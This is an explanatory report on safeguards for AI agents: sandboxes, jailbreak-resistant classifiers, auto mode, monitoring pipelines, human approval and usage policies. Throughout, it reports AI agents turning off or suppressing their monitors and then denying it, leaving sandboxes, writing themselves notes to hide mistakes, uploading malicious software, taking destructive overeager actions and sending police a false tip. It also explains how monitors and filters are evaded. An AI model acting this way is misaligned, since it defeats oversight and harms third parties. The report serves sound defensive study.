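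Smaller sandboxes expose less code to attack, and the results for Firecracker suggest that this makes a real difference, so the second view goes too far in treating all sandboxes alike. Developers can also use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Trail of Bits reported the flaws its agent found. Whether developers can stay ahead depends partly on how quickly fixes reach users, and Trail of Bits now considers Linux versions that are slow to deliver them unsafe for sandboxing.

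Escape attempts also take time and tend to be easy to notice. The agent in the Trail of Bits test repeatedly crashed the host, and an operator who noticed the first crash could have shut it down. A strong sandbox protects better when someone monitors it and each job ends after a short time. Trail of Bits recommends both, and a fresh environment for each job.

An operator can avoid much of the dispute by removing the connection an agent would exploit. OpenAI now runs its frontier training and most of its evaluations without live internet access. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* describes an "offline world" in which agents browse stored copies of web pages. The isolation is incomplete because OpenAI needs some connections to run and monitor the experiments. Outside assessors also cautioned that they had not verified all of its repairs. This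 approach is far more practical for training than for agents that need live access to do their work, such as booking a train ticket.

Current evidence favours a micro-VM on a promptly updated host over a container, and a carefully configured container over no sandbox. An ordinary agent that makes honest mistakes is unlikely to find a new flaw in a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, but an agent with strong security skills needs a safeguard beyond the sandbox.

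### Harm that stays inside the limits

Even the strictest isolation does not affect what an agent writes. A sandboxed agent can still write a fraudulent email or give a manager false sales figures, and the harm occurs when a person acts on the text. NVIDIA's guidance explicitly leaves it to the user to deal with inaccurate and manipulated output. Likewise, if an agent writes a payment system with a security hole, the hole is still there when the developer deploys the system outside the sandbox.

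A sandbox also doesn't stop an agent from misusing the access it has been given, as with the cancelled gym booking. Cowork can only touch files in the folder its user selects, but it can still ruin those files. *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, advice from the consultancy Thoughtworks on a popular open-source agent, describes sandboxing as a choice about what the owner is willing to let the agent access and what they are willing to lose.

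Agents in separate sandboxes can influence one another through anything they share. In a passage Willison quotes, Green describes agents that changed each other's behavior by leaving instructions in a shared store of software packages. He warns that personal agents could do the same through email or shared documents. An operator could give each agent its own store, but agents that work together have to exchange something, and limiting their connections does not filter harmful messages from helpful ones.

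## Classifiers that block requests and actions

A classifier evaluates the meaning of a text or an action, so it can block some of the harm that a sandbox allows. It can also make mistakes, allowing harm or blocking legitimate work.

### Where a classifier sits

Developers place classifiers at four points.

| What the classifier checks | When it acts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Before the model starts | The answer does not exist yet |
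| The model's output | While the model is writing | The user may already have read part of the answer |
| Material a tool returns | Before the agent reads it | Hidden instructions can resemble ordinary text |
| A proposed command | Before it runs | The classifier has to work out what the command would do and whether the user wanted it |

The first two positions are enough for a chatbot that only answers questions, since any harm comes from its words. An agent also needs the other two, because it reads material from strangers and takes actions.

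### Training on a written constitution

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the four steps Anthropic used to train filters to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

1. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden subjects. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden.
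2. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers on all of these subjects.
3. Other programs translated and paraphrased the examples, combined them with known jailbreaks and generated new attacks.
4. The researchers added a large number of harmless conversations and fine-tuned a language model to tell the harmful examples from the rest.

When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the constitution and generate new training data. Without the list of permitted subjects, the filter blocks too much legitimate work.

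The output filter gives a new score after every token, estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the answer stops there.

### Choosing the threshold

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harm but also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic's 2025 prototype, designed primarily for robustness, refused about 44 per cent of claude.ai traffic, which would have made it impractical to deploy. For a later version, Anthropic expanded the list of permitted subjects, added training data and reset the threshold. That version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

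To set the later threshold, Sharma and colleagues first decided how many false alarms they could accept on several sets of ordinary requests. They then chose the setting that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. A developer who works this way has to accept the resulting miss rate, and needs a better classifier to reduce both misses and false alarms.

### What thousands of hours of attacks found

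Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

Universal jailbreaks matter most because a weapon takes many steps to make, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. The most successful tester got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. An attacker with a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps would have about a 0.6 per cent chance (0.6¹⁰) of getting all ten. Sharma and colleagues offer a similar calculation only as an illustration, because real steps are not independent or equally hard.

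The people in this test attacked the prototype that refused 44 per cent of traffic. The practical version faced only automated attacks. It cut their success rate from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. So in 2025, Anthropic had not shown that one system could both withstand determined human attackers and avoid refusing ordinary users.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, came much closer. Further attacks had shown that a request and its answer can each look harmless when filtered separately, so the researchers replaced the separate filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together. To save money, they then added a cheaper classifier that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

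In the final version, the first classifier is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to internal signals that the guarded model already produces as it writes. The probe therefore takes almost no extra compute. It passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide on those exchanges.

The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

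| Design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The fall in cost is large and clear, but the gain in robustness over the older design is less certain. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found one serious vulnerability, and no attack got answers to all eight questions. At the rate for the separate filters, they would have found three to four serious vulnerabilities on average in the same number of queries, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounties between tests.

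Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Testers who adapt their attacks to a published filter have generally got past it eventually.

An attack that gets past a filter can also make the model less capable. Two successful attacks on the older filters cut the guarded model's score on a set of hard science questions from 74 per cent to 49 per cent in one case and 32 per cent in the other. Cunningham and colleagues do not find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce the model's abilities less.

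All of these tests used fixed questions put to a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues leave open how well such filters work in other settings, including agents that act through tools.

### Auto mode reviews what an agent does

Claude Code's auto mode checks both tool output and proposed commands, the two most important places to check an agent. A probe scans the files, web pages and other material that tools return, and adds a warning if something looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, but does not remove the material. A second classifier blocks proposed commands that it rates as too risky. It blocks about 83 per cent of overeager actions, in which the agent does more than the user authorised, and about 0.4 per cent of benign ones.

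The command classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not justify a bad command to the classifier, and the tool results because they can contain hidden instructions. For example, a file might contain an instruction to send the user's passwords to a website. If the agent tries to follow it, the classifier can still detect that the user didn't ask for this, even though it never reads the file.

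Because the classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations or tool results, it cannot tell whether an agent that cancels job "abc123" looked up the ID or invented it. But when Anthropic included this material, the classifier became worse at detecting overeager actions. Anthropic also tested a version that left out the user's messages along with the explanations and tool results. It had the fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

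Work that one agent passes to another needs an extra check. The first agent's instructions look like a user's to the classifier monitoring the second agent, so everything the second agent does appears authorised. Auto mode therefore also reviews the task at handover, when it is still clear that an agent chose it.

Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt injection attempts on each of several models. None succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifiers help, because only 0.09 per cent of attempts (about two in 2,160) succeeded against the latest Claude models without them. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol better show how much this kind of reviewer can add. Attacks on that model succeeded 19 per cent of the time with full access and 5.8 per cent of the time with OpenAI's automatic review, which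 OpenAI updated after the test.

### One layer inside a sandbox

Anthropic argues that classifiers cannot be the only safeguard because they are probabilistic. They change only what an agent is likely to do, so a sandbox is still needed to limit what it can do. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, for example, only limits on the environment could have protected the credentials. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a third-party guide, repeats Anthropic's advice to use auto mode in isolated environments, not as a replacement for them.

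Unlike a sandbox, a classifier can block harmful uses of legitimate access. At Anthropic, one agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. According to Anthropic, auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A sandbox that let the agent manage those jobs would also have let it delete them.

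Many people are likely to use auto mode without a sandbox, because a sandbox needs new settings for each new tool and Anthropic designed auto mode partly for situations where limits on the environment are unavailable. These users depend largely on the classifier. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that a person review each action.

### One model released in two forms

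In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners with some safeguards lifted, while Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra classifiers. Both have the same weights, so Fable 5 has every dangerous skill that Mythos 5 has. Anthropic relies on the classifiers to limit the use of those skills because it can't remove the skills without damaging the rest of the model.

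Much depends on these classifiers. Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. The model's system card describes breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its outputs, and work that would speed up frontier AI development. In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers a classifier goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. This design combines an added control with a capability limit, since the classifier decides which model answers and the weaker model limits the harm the answer can do. It also makes false alarms less disruptive,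 because the user still gets a reply.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk uses with legitimate purposes, such as breaking into a client's network to test its defences, which they should also block for now.
- Low-risk uses, such as scanning systems that are open to the public. The classifiers should allow many of these but still block a large share.
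- Benign uses, such as fixing a known flaw, which they should allow.

The company calls the harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution a "safety margin", and made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It had put robustness ahead of precision to release the model sooner. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that cites the system card, reports that 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's attempts at a benchmark of command-line tasks triggered a refusal and continued on Opus 4.8.

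Better training can remove only some of these false alarms, because a professional tester and a criminal may send the same request to break into a network. A classifier that reads only the text cannot determine who sent the request or whether the network's owner agreed. Vetting users, as Anthropic does for Mythos 5, provides that information.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, defends the arrangement by arguing that the public would otherwise have had Opus. A user who is sent to Opus for 5 per cent of requests still gets the stronger model for the other 95 per cent. This is a good argument about usefulness. It also applies to added controls in general, which can preserve harmless uses that would be lost if an inherent safeguard removed the hazard itself. It does not address how much harm would follow if the classifiers failed.

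Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company has since rewritten the biology classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier to allow more benign work. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic reports 60 per cent fewer false alarms in cybersecurity. Part of that drop came from a rule change that lets users look for software flaws with the model, though not write attacks that exploit them. Fable 5.1 and its restricted counterpart also have Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity skills so far, so the filter became more permissive as the potential for harm grew.

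### When the filter is not there

A filter works only where somebody has connected it, whereas a model that lacks a skill lacks it wherever it runs. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an error in which outside contractors' work ran without Anthropic's biology classifiers because it was labeled "internal use". The error involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that it lasted eleven months. Testing the classifiers' accuracy would not have revealed the error, because the exchanges never reached them.

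Errors in the surrounding software can also weaken a filter. During the 2025 competition, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had raised an alarm, which made one report look like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found the error. Operators therefore have to test the whole system, including what happens after an alarm.

Anyone who stole Mythos 5's weights would have the model without its classifiers. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining the model's biological capabilities this way.

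### Blind spots in common

Developers often build a classifier from a model related to the one it guards. Sharma and colleagues' prototype filters were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also the model they protected. Related models learn from similar data, so if the model misclassifies a disguised request as harmless, the filter may well do the same.

Auto mode appears to have this problem. An agent asked to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may force-push, overwriting the project's shared history, because it mistakes a vague request for permission. Most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined involved the same mistake. That may be why the classifier missed real overeager actions about three times as often as artificial attempts to leak data, although the two sets also contain different kinds of action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but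 found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Cunningham and colleagues measured a similar effect between filters. On attempted jailbreaks, two classifiers, both made from Anthropic's models, gave scores more similar to each other's than to the probe's. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe needs almost no computation. The gain came from the probe's use of a different source of information, the guarded model's internal signals, while adding a second, similar classifier helped much less. The researchers did not measure how often the filters and the guarded model itself fail on the same inputs.

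### Fixed rules in ordinary code

A fixed rule, such as a list of approved websites, does not interpret language, so it has no such overlap with the model. Like CaMeL's policy checks, it is unaffected by clever wording but covers only what its author foresaw. For example, a rule can block every force-push but cannot tell whether the user asked for a particular one.

People also write rules that are too broad. In June 2026, about 5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a standing rule that let the agent run any shell command. Another 43 per cent had rules that were nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. The software enforced these rules as written, which left almost nothing for the user to approve. Auto mode ignores such rules so that the commands reach the classifier, but Anthropic concedes that its list of overly broad rules is bound to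 be incomplete.

Strengthening a classifier can also make it miss attacks it would have caught before, whereas adding an address to a list of blocked sites does not unblock any of the others. After Apollo Research attacked auto mode, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, which then caught about half of the new attacks it would previously have missed but missed about 2 per cent of those it would previously have caught.

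Some safeguards that look like fixed rules depend on a learned model. Auto mode has "hard denies", categories of action that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company, but the classifier still has to recognise that an action falls into one of them. Egress control is more dependable when a company can state a prohibition exactly, for example that an agent may contact only three named services. The company still needs the classifier for questions that no list can settle, such as whether "clean up old branches" covers branches that colleagues are still using.

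## Monitoring and human approval

Monitoring is meant to let someone notice a harmful action that a classifier missed and stop the agent before it does more damage. A company can also have a person approve each action before the agent takes it.

### Five steps from event to response

A record of an event does not reduce harm by itself. Monitoring helps only if a system records the event, a filter or a person flags the record, someone reads the flag, the reader understands it, and someone acts before the harm is complete. Its reliability is the product of five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps worked:

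R = P(recorded) × P(flagged) × P(read) × P(understood) × P(acted on in time)

The values in this table are assumed, to show how the formula works.

| Step | Assumed probability | Chance that every step so far has worked |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 95% | 95% |
| Flagged | 90% | 86% |
| Read | 80% | 68% |
| Understood | 90% | 62% |
| Acted on in time | 70% | 43% |

Each step works at least 70 per cent of the time, but the whole chain works only 43 per cent of the time. Reducing the share of events the detector misses from 10 to 1 per cent would raise that total to only 47 per cent, while raising the chance of timely action from 70 to 95 per cent would raise it to 58 per cent.

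Monitoring fails when nobody has turned it on. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that the Hugging Face incident began in internal tests where OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour. A company can also monitor an agent but not the programs it starts. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), OpenAI found several cases in which a monitored agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off.

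In another case at OpenAI, a researcher told an agent not to post messages in Slack, and the agent took this to include safety alerts and had them suppressed. The monitor kept recording findings, but no person received them, so there was almost no chance that anyone would respond, however good the detector was.

People can also misjudge the flags they read. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flagged faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Human reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false positives, and the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Asking the agent what it did cannot replace checking the record. A second OpenAI agent removed a monitor while rewriting some software and denied it when the user asked directly.

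### Millions of records to read

After finding that its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent. Spending one minute on each would take a person about 85 working years, so Anthropic had Claude review them. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity.

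Even the cases that deserve investigation can be numerous. *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (News, 2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, including failed attempts to get around safeguards. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the companies.

OpenAI reduces the reading load by using cheap checks first and expensive ones later. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* and Diario TI describe four layers:

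1. Probes scan the model's internal signals. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can read the agent's full history.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

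The second-layer reviewer also receives a random 5 per cent of the traffic that the probes did not flag, which lets OpenAI estimate how many problems the probes miss. If the reviewer found three real problems in the sample, the estimate would be about 60 in all (3 ÷ 0.05). This estimate leaves out problems the reviewer cannot recognise, and any single missed problem has only a 5 per cent chance of being in the sample. Traffic from OpenAI's frontier training runs and internal coding agents skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer.

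### What a monitor can watch

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Which files the agent changed and which tools it used | The purpose of an action that looks ordinary |
| Network traffic | Contact with an unexpected destination | Harm inside the agent's environment, or data sent through an approved service |
| Account patterns | Repeated misuse, or several accounts working together | A first offence, or an honest customer whose agent makes a mistake |
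| Written reasoning | A plan and its purpose, sometimes before the agent acts | Whatever the model leaves out or gets wrong |

Even a complete action log can be useless to an investigator. Anthropic points out that when hidden instructions trick an agent into sending data out, the log records only a successful, authorised request.

A series of actions can also be harmful even when each action is harmless on its own. OpenAI concluded in July 2026 that checking individual actions was no longer enough for models that work for hours or days, because it does not reveal the intent of the whole sequence. IT Brief UK reports that the company instead moved to monitoring whole trajectories, meaning all the steps an agent takes on a task. A monitor that reads more of a trajectory has more context, but the agent has also had more time to do damage before a pattern emerges.

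Account patterns are most useful against people who misuse an agent, since they tend to do so repeatedly. They are less useful against an agent's own errors, which can happen in any account. Network traffic is easier to check automatically than the other sources because a connection to an unapproved address is suspicious regardless of why the agent made it.

### How far written reasoning reveals intent

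Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, in ordinary language before they act. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models often stated plainly that they meant to cheat on a task, in phrases such as "Let's hack". A second model could flag such reasoning. When the researchers penalised these thoughts in training, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models learned to hide their intent. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

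Developers can accidentally break the rule against training on a model's reasoning. By spring 2026, Anthropic had discovered that it had done so in a fraction of its training runs because of several configuration mistakes. It then changed its systems to make this less likely. Such training could reduce what OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI measures monitorability during training and again before deployment.

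OpenAI's reports from 2026 show that models still often write down what they intend. In one internal case, a model took steps to get past a security scanner to retrieve other systems' private solutions. According to IT Brief UK, the model stated this purpose in its reasoning and in comments to the user.

Agents on long jobs also write summaries of their work so that they can continue when the earlier text no longer fits in memory. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* reports that some GPT-5.6 Sol agents used these summaries to tell themselves to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour. OpenAI detected this in 2.15 per cent of the summaries it monitored during that model's training, compared with 0.27 per cent for the newer GPT-6 Astra. These rates don't show whether Astra conceals less or is only less likely to write down that it intends to.

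Anthropic's evidence is less encouraging. In the most serious of its four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic first accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Its researchers later reran the model from points in the transcript with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model acknowledge possible harm more often, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what it wrote.

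Anthropic tested its current safeguards on the incidents to see which would have caught them. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the fact caught all of them except the Mythos 5 incident, where it accepted the same explanation, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, caught such behaviour reliably. The company ran these tests after studying the incidents, so they do not show how the monitors would perform on a new kind of failure.

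A monitor can also miss a model that deliberately evades it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is concerned models may understand their oversight better than researchers believe.

Even candid reasoning can leave an agent's motive unclear. Both OpenAI agents that weakened their monitors first considered in their reasoning whether to keep them, yet OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for what they did. A harmful plan in an agent's written reasoning is therefore strong evidence that it intends harm, but finding no such plan is only weak evidence that it doesn't. A monitor should check an agent's explanation against its actions and should not dismiss an alarm just because the explanation is good.

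### From seven months to 15 minutes

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent and perform sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page did not describe a suspect.

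Anthropic disclosed the fake police tip on 9 October in a report on unintended model actions, which The Business Times covers in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), a hostile commentary that cites the police statement, gives 28 September as the date of discovery, 72 days after the tip. Anthropic told the police nine days later, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". A spam filter belonging to the police, not Anthropic, had caught the tip, so it never reached the unit that vets tips for detectives.

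The table compares this delay with others the companies have disclosed. Mediafax gives the dates for two of the OpenAI cases, and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the third.

| What happened | Date in 2026 | Time until the company found it |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test | January | About 7 months |
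| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip | 18 July | 72 days |
| An unreleased OpenAI model wrote instructions resembling a jailbreak into its own summaries | 18 July | 22 days |
| An OpenAI model used an access key that someone had left exposed online | 15 May | 10 days |
| An OpenAI model in training reached the live internet | September | 15 minutes |

The January incident took longest to find. Anthropic's earlier company-wide review for such cases had missed it, according to The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing*. That review covered about 141,000 transcripts, but the search that selected them had left out a set that also had internet access. The table probably understates typical delays, because it can include only incidents that somebody eventually found.

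In the September case, a live monitor raised an alert, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident with its current monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that OpenAI ran this reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI also knew which attack it was looking for.

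Part of any delay comes from how often the monitor checks. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes on its frontier training runs and internal coding agents. With checks 30 minutes apart, a harmful action at a random moment goes unseen by the reviewer for an average of 15 minutes, half the interval.

Whether 15 minutes is fast enough depends on how quickly the harm happens. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, which would have left plenty of time to intervene. Submitting a form takes seconds, so a monitor with a 15-minute delay could not have prevented the false tip, but it could have let Anthropic warn the police the same evening.

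### Human approval

Human approval avoids this delay, because the agent waits for an answer before it acts. Claude Code could originally read files freely but had to ask the user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 per cent of these requests.

That figure alone does not show that users were careless, because most of an agent's requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. A better measure is the share of dangerous requests that people stop, which was 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's study of paid testers. By that measure, human approval had a probability of failure on demand of about 86 per cent and reduced harmful actions by a factor of less than 1.2, far short of the tenfold reduction expected of a layer of protection. Testers may take less care than people whose own files are at risk,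 but those people would have to stop 90 per cent of dangerous requests to meet that standard.

Anthropic attributes part of the problem to approval fatigue, which appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. The more requests users saw, the less attention they paid to each. An approval step can reduce safety if users rely on it but have stopped reading the requests.

One remedy is to ask users for approval less often. Claude Code's sandbox cut requests by 84 per cent. At that rate, a user who previously saw 100 requests a day would see 16, and could spend six times as long on each without spending more time overall, but might still not review them carefully.

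Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They have largely stopped checking individual steps and instead intervene when the agent goes off track. This resembles monitoring in which one person must notice the problem, understand it and act in time. It may be a better use of attention than approving a long series of harmless commands. However, Anthropic warns that it works only for users technical and attentive enough to notice when an agent is going off track, and that noticing becomes harder as agents write more complicated commands or work in groups.

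Approval is likely to work best for a few decisions that are hard to reverse and easy to understand. A manager can judge a payment if the screen shows the recipient and the amount, but cannot judge a page of shell commands. A summary written by the agent would not solve this problem, since the agent may have misunderstood or misreported what the commands do. The details on the screen should come from the software that will carry out the action.

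### Failures nobody foresaw

Monitoring can detect harm that no rule covers. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic had told Haiku 4.5 not to log in, open accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or do anything destructive, but nobody had thought to forbid submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the problem very late, though it would never have done so through a fixed rule.

Investigators can also search for problems without first specifying them. OpenAI has models look through past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood worsened and assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong to cause it. They group the results to find common themes. The change in mood is only a clue, since a user may be upset for other reasons.

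Some failures are too rare to appear in tests before release. If an agent does something harmful once in 100,000 tasks, a company would have to observe about 300,000 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A popular product can reach that number quickly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that rare failures may take a long time to observe and that monitors may still miss some.

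The records also help companies repair their other safeguards. Anthropic found in its investigation that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added one. After finding the false tip and similar cases, it also restricted some types of internet access during training, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. But OpenAI notes that safeguards that stop an action also limit what researchers can learn about how the model would have behaved without them.

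Monitoring also lets a company shut an agent down. After the September alert, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its frontier models while it strengthened their containment. If a model tries to escape the test environment during Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests, the company's new monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Not every monitoring alert shuts an agent down. OpenAI gave neither of the two incidents in which agents weakened their monitors its highest severity rating, the only one that alerts its security team immediately, and neither run stopped automatically. The company now plans to require a documented argument that monitoring is adequate for each category of work, and to automatically terminate work that doesn't meet this requirement.

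## Usage policies and written rules

A company needs a rule to act on when it catches someone misusing its agent. Usage policies set out what customers may not do with a model, such as write ransomware. Contracts add terms, and an operator, a business that builds a product on another company's model, usually agrees to hold its own users to the provider's rules. These documents apply to people and depend on the threat of sanctions.

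Other written rules are addressed to the agent itself. An operator can put them in the system prompt, the text that the model receives before the user's first message. The developer can also train norms into the model, such as stopping when a task needs access that nobody has granted. An agent has no account to lose and cannot be sued, so these rules work only to the extent that training has made the model follow them.

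The hierarchy of controls ranks all written rules near the bottom for effectiveness, along with manuals and training courses. The record of 2026 largely supports that ranking for rules that apply to people, but instructions to agents did much better in tests.

### Identity checks, bans and lawsuits

A provider can check who its customers are before giving them access. Anthropic does this strictly when it vets partners for Claude Mythos 5. It does so more loosely when it refuses to offer commercial access to Claude in China, a restriction that works only if the company knows where a customer really is. After granting access, a provider can restrict or close a customer's account, sue for breach of contract, or pass evidence to the authorities.

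These sanctions work best on users with something to lose, such as a business with a signed contract and a reputation. A criminal can give a false name and open another account after a ban. A lawsuit may take years, and it requires a defendant whom somebody can identify and a court has jurisdiction over.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Reasons for a ban include breaking its usage policy, terms of service or regional limits. This total can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many people broke the rules and kept their accounts. It also counts accounts rather than people. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a single reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one the company closed.

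### What enforcement caught in 2026, and how late

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from hacking and surveillance to weapons development and scams. The company picked the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical. The table shows how far four of these operations had gone, based on accounts of the report in The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance*, Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* and Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic*.

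| Users | What they used Claude for | How far it had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Two linked units in Iran, with 16 accounts | Surveillance of Iranians | They claimed to have watched or profiled 6,388 people over a year |
| A group in Yemen | Software for a guided rocket and missiles | It had test-fired the rocket, apparently without success |
| A researcher outside the United States | Planning experiments on dangerous bird flu viruses | Several weeks and thousands of messages |
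| Rival AI developers | Training their own models on Claude's answers, known as distillation | More than 151 million exchanges from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts between May and July |

These users got a lot of work out of Claude, and the accounts in the distillation case averaged about 43,000 exchanges each. A ban prevents further use, but it cannot recover software a group has already written or answers a rival has already copied.

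In one biology case, a classifier stopped a request before the model answered it, but the ban that followed held for only a few days. In May, according to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a reseller that served dozens of researchers in a country where the company does not offer its models. It banned the accounts and worked with partners to take the reseller's service down. The operator returned under new identities within days, and within weeks Claude was helping to edit write-ups of the same research. Even a lasting ban would have had limited effect, because when Claude refused requests, the reseller passed them to a competitor's more permissive model.

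Providers can also find it hard to tell whether somebody has broken a rule. Research on how a virus spreads may serve public health or a weapons programme, and Anthropic could not always tell which. In the biology cases it therefore went beyond bans, and its responses included outright refusals, weaker models and closer monitoring, according to the Tribune. It had also gone further after an earlier cybercrime case, when it banned the accounts on discovery and then built a classifier for that type of activity (Anthropic, 2025). Such classifiers may be the more lasting benefit of enforcement, since they check everybody's requests rather than stopping a single offender.

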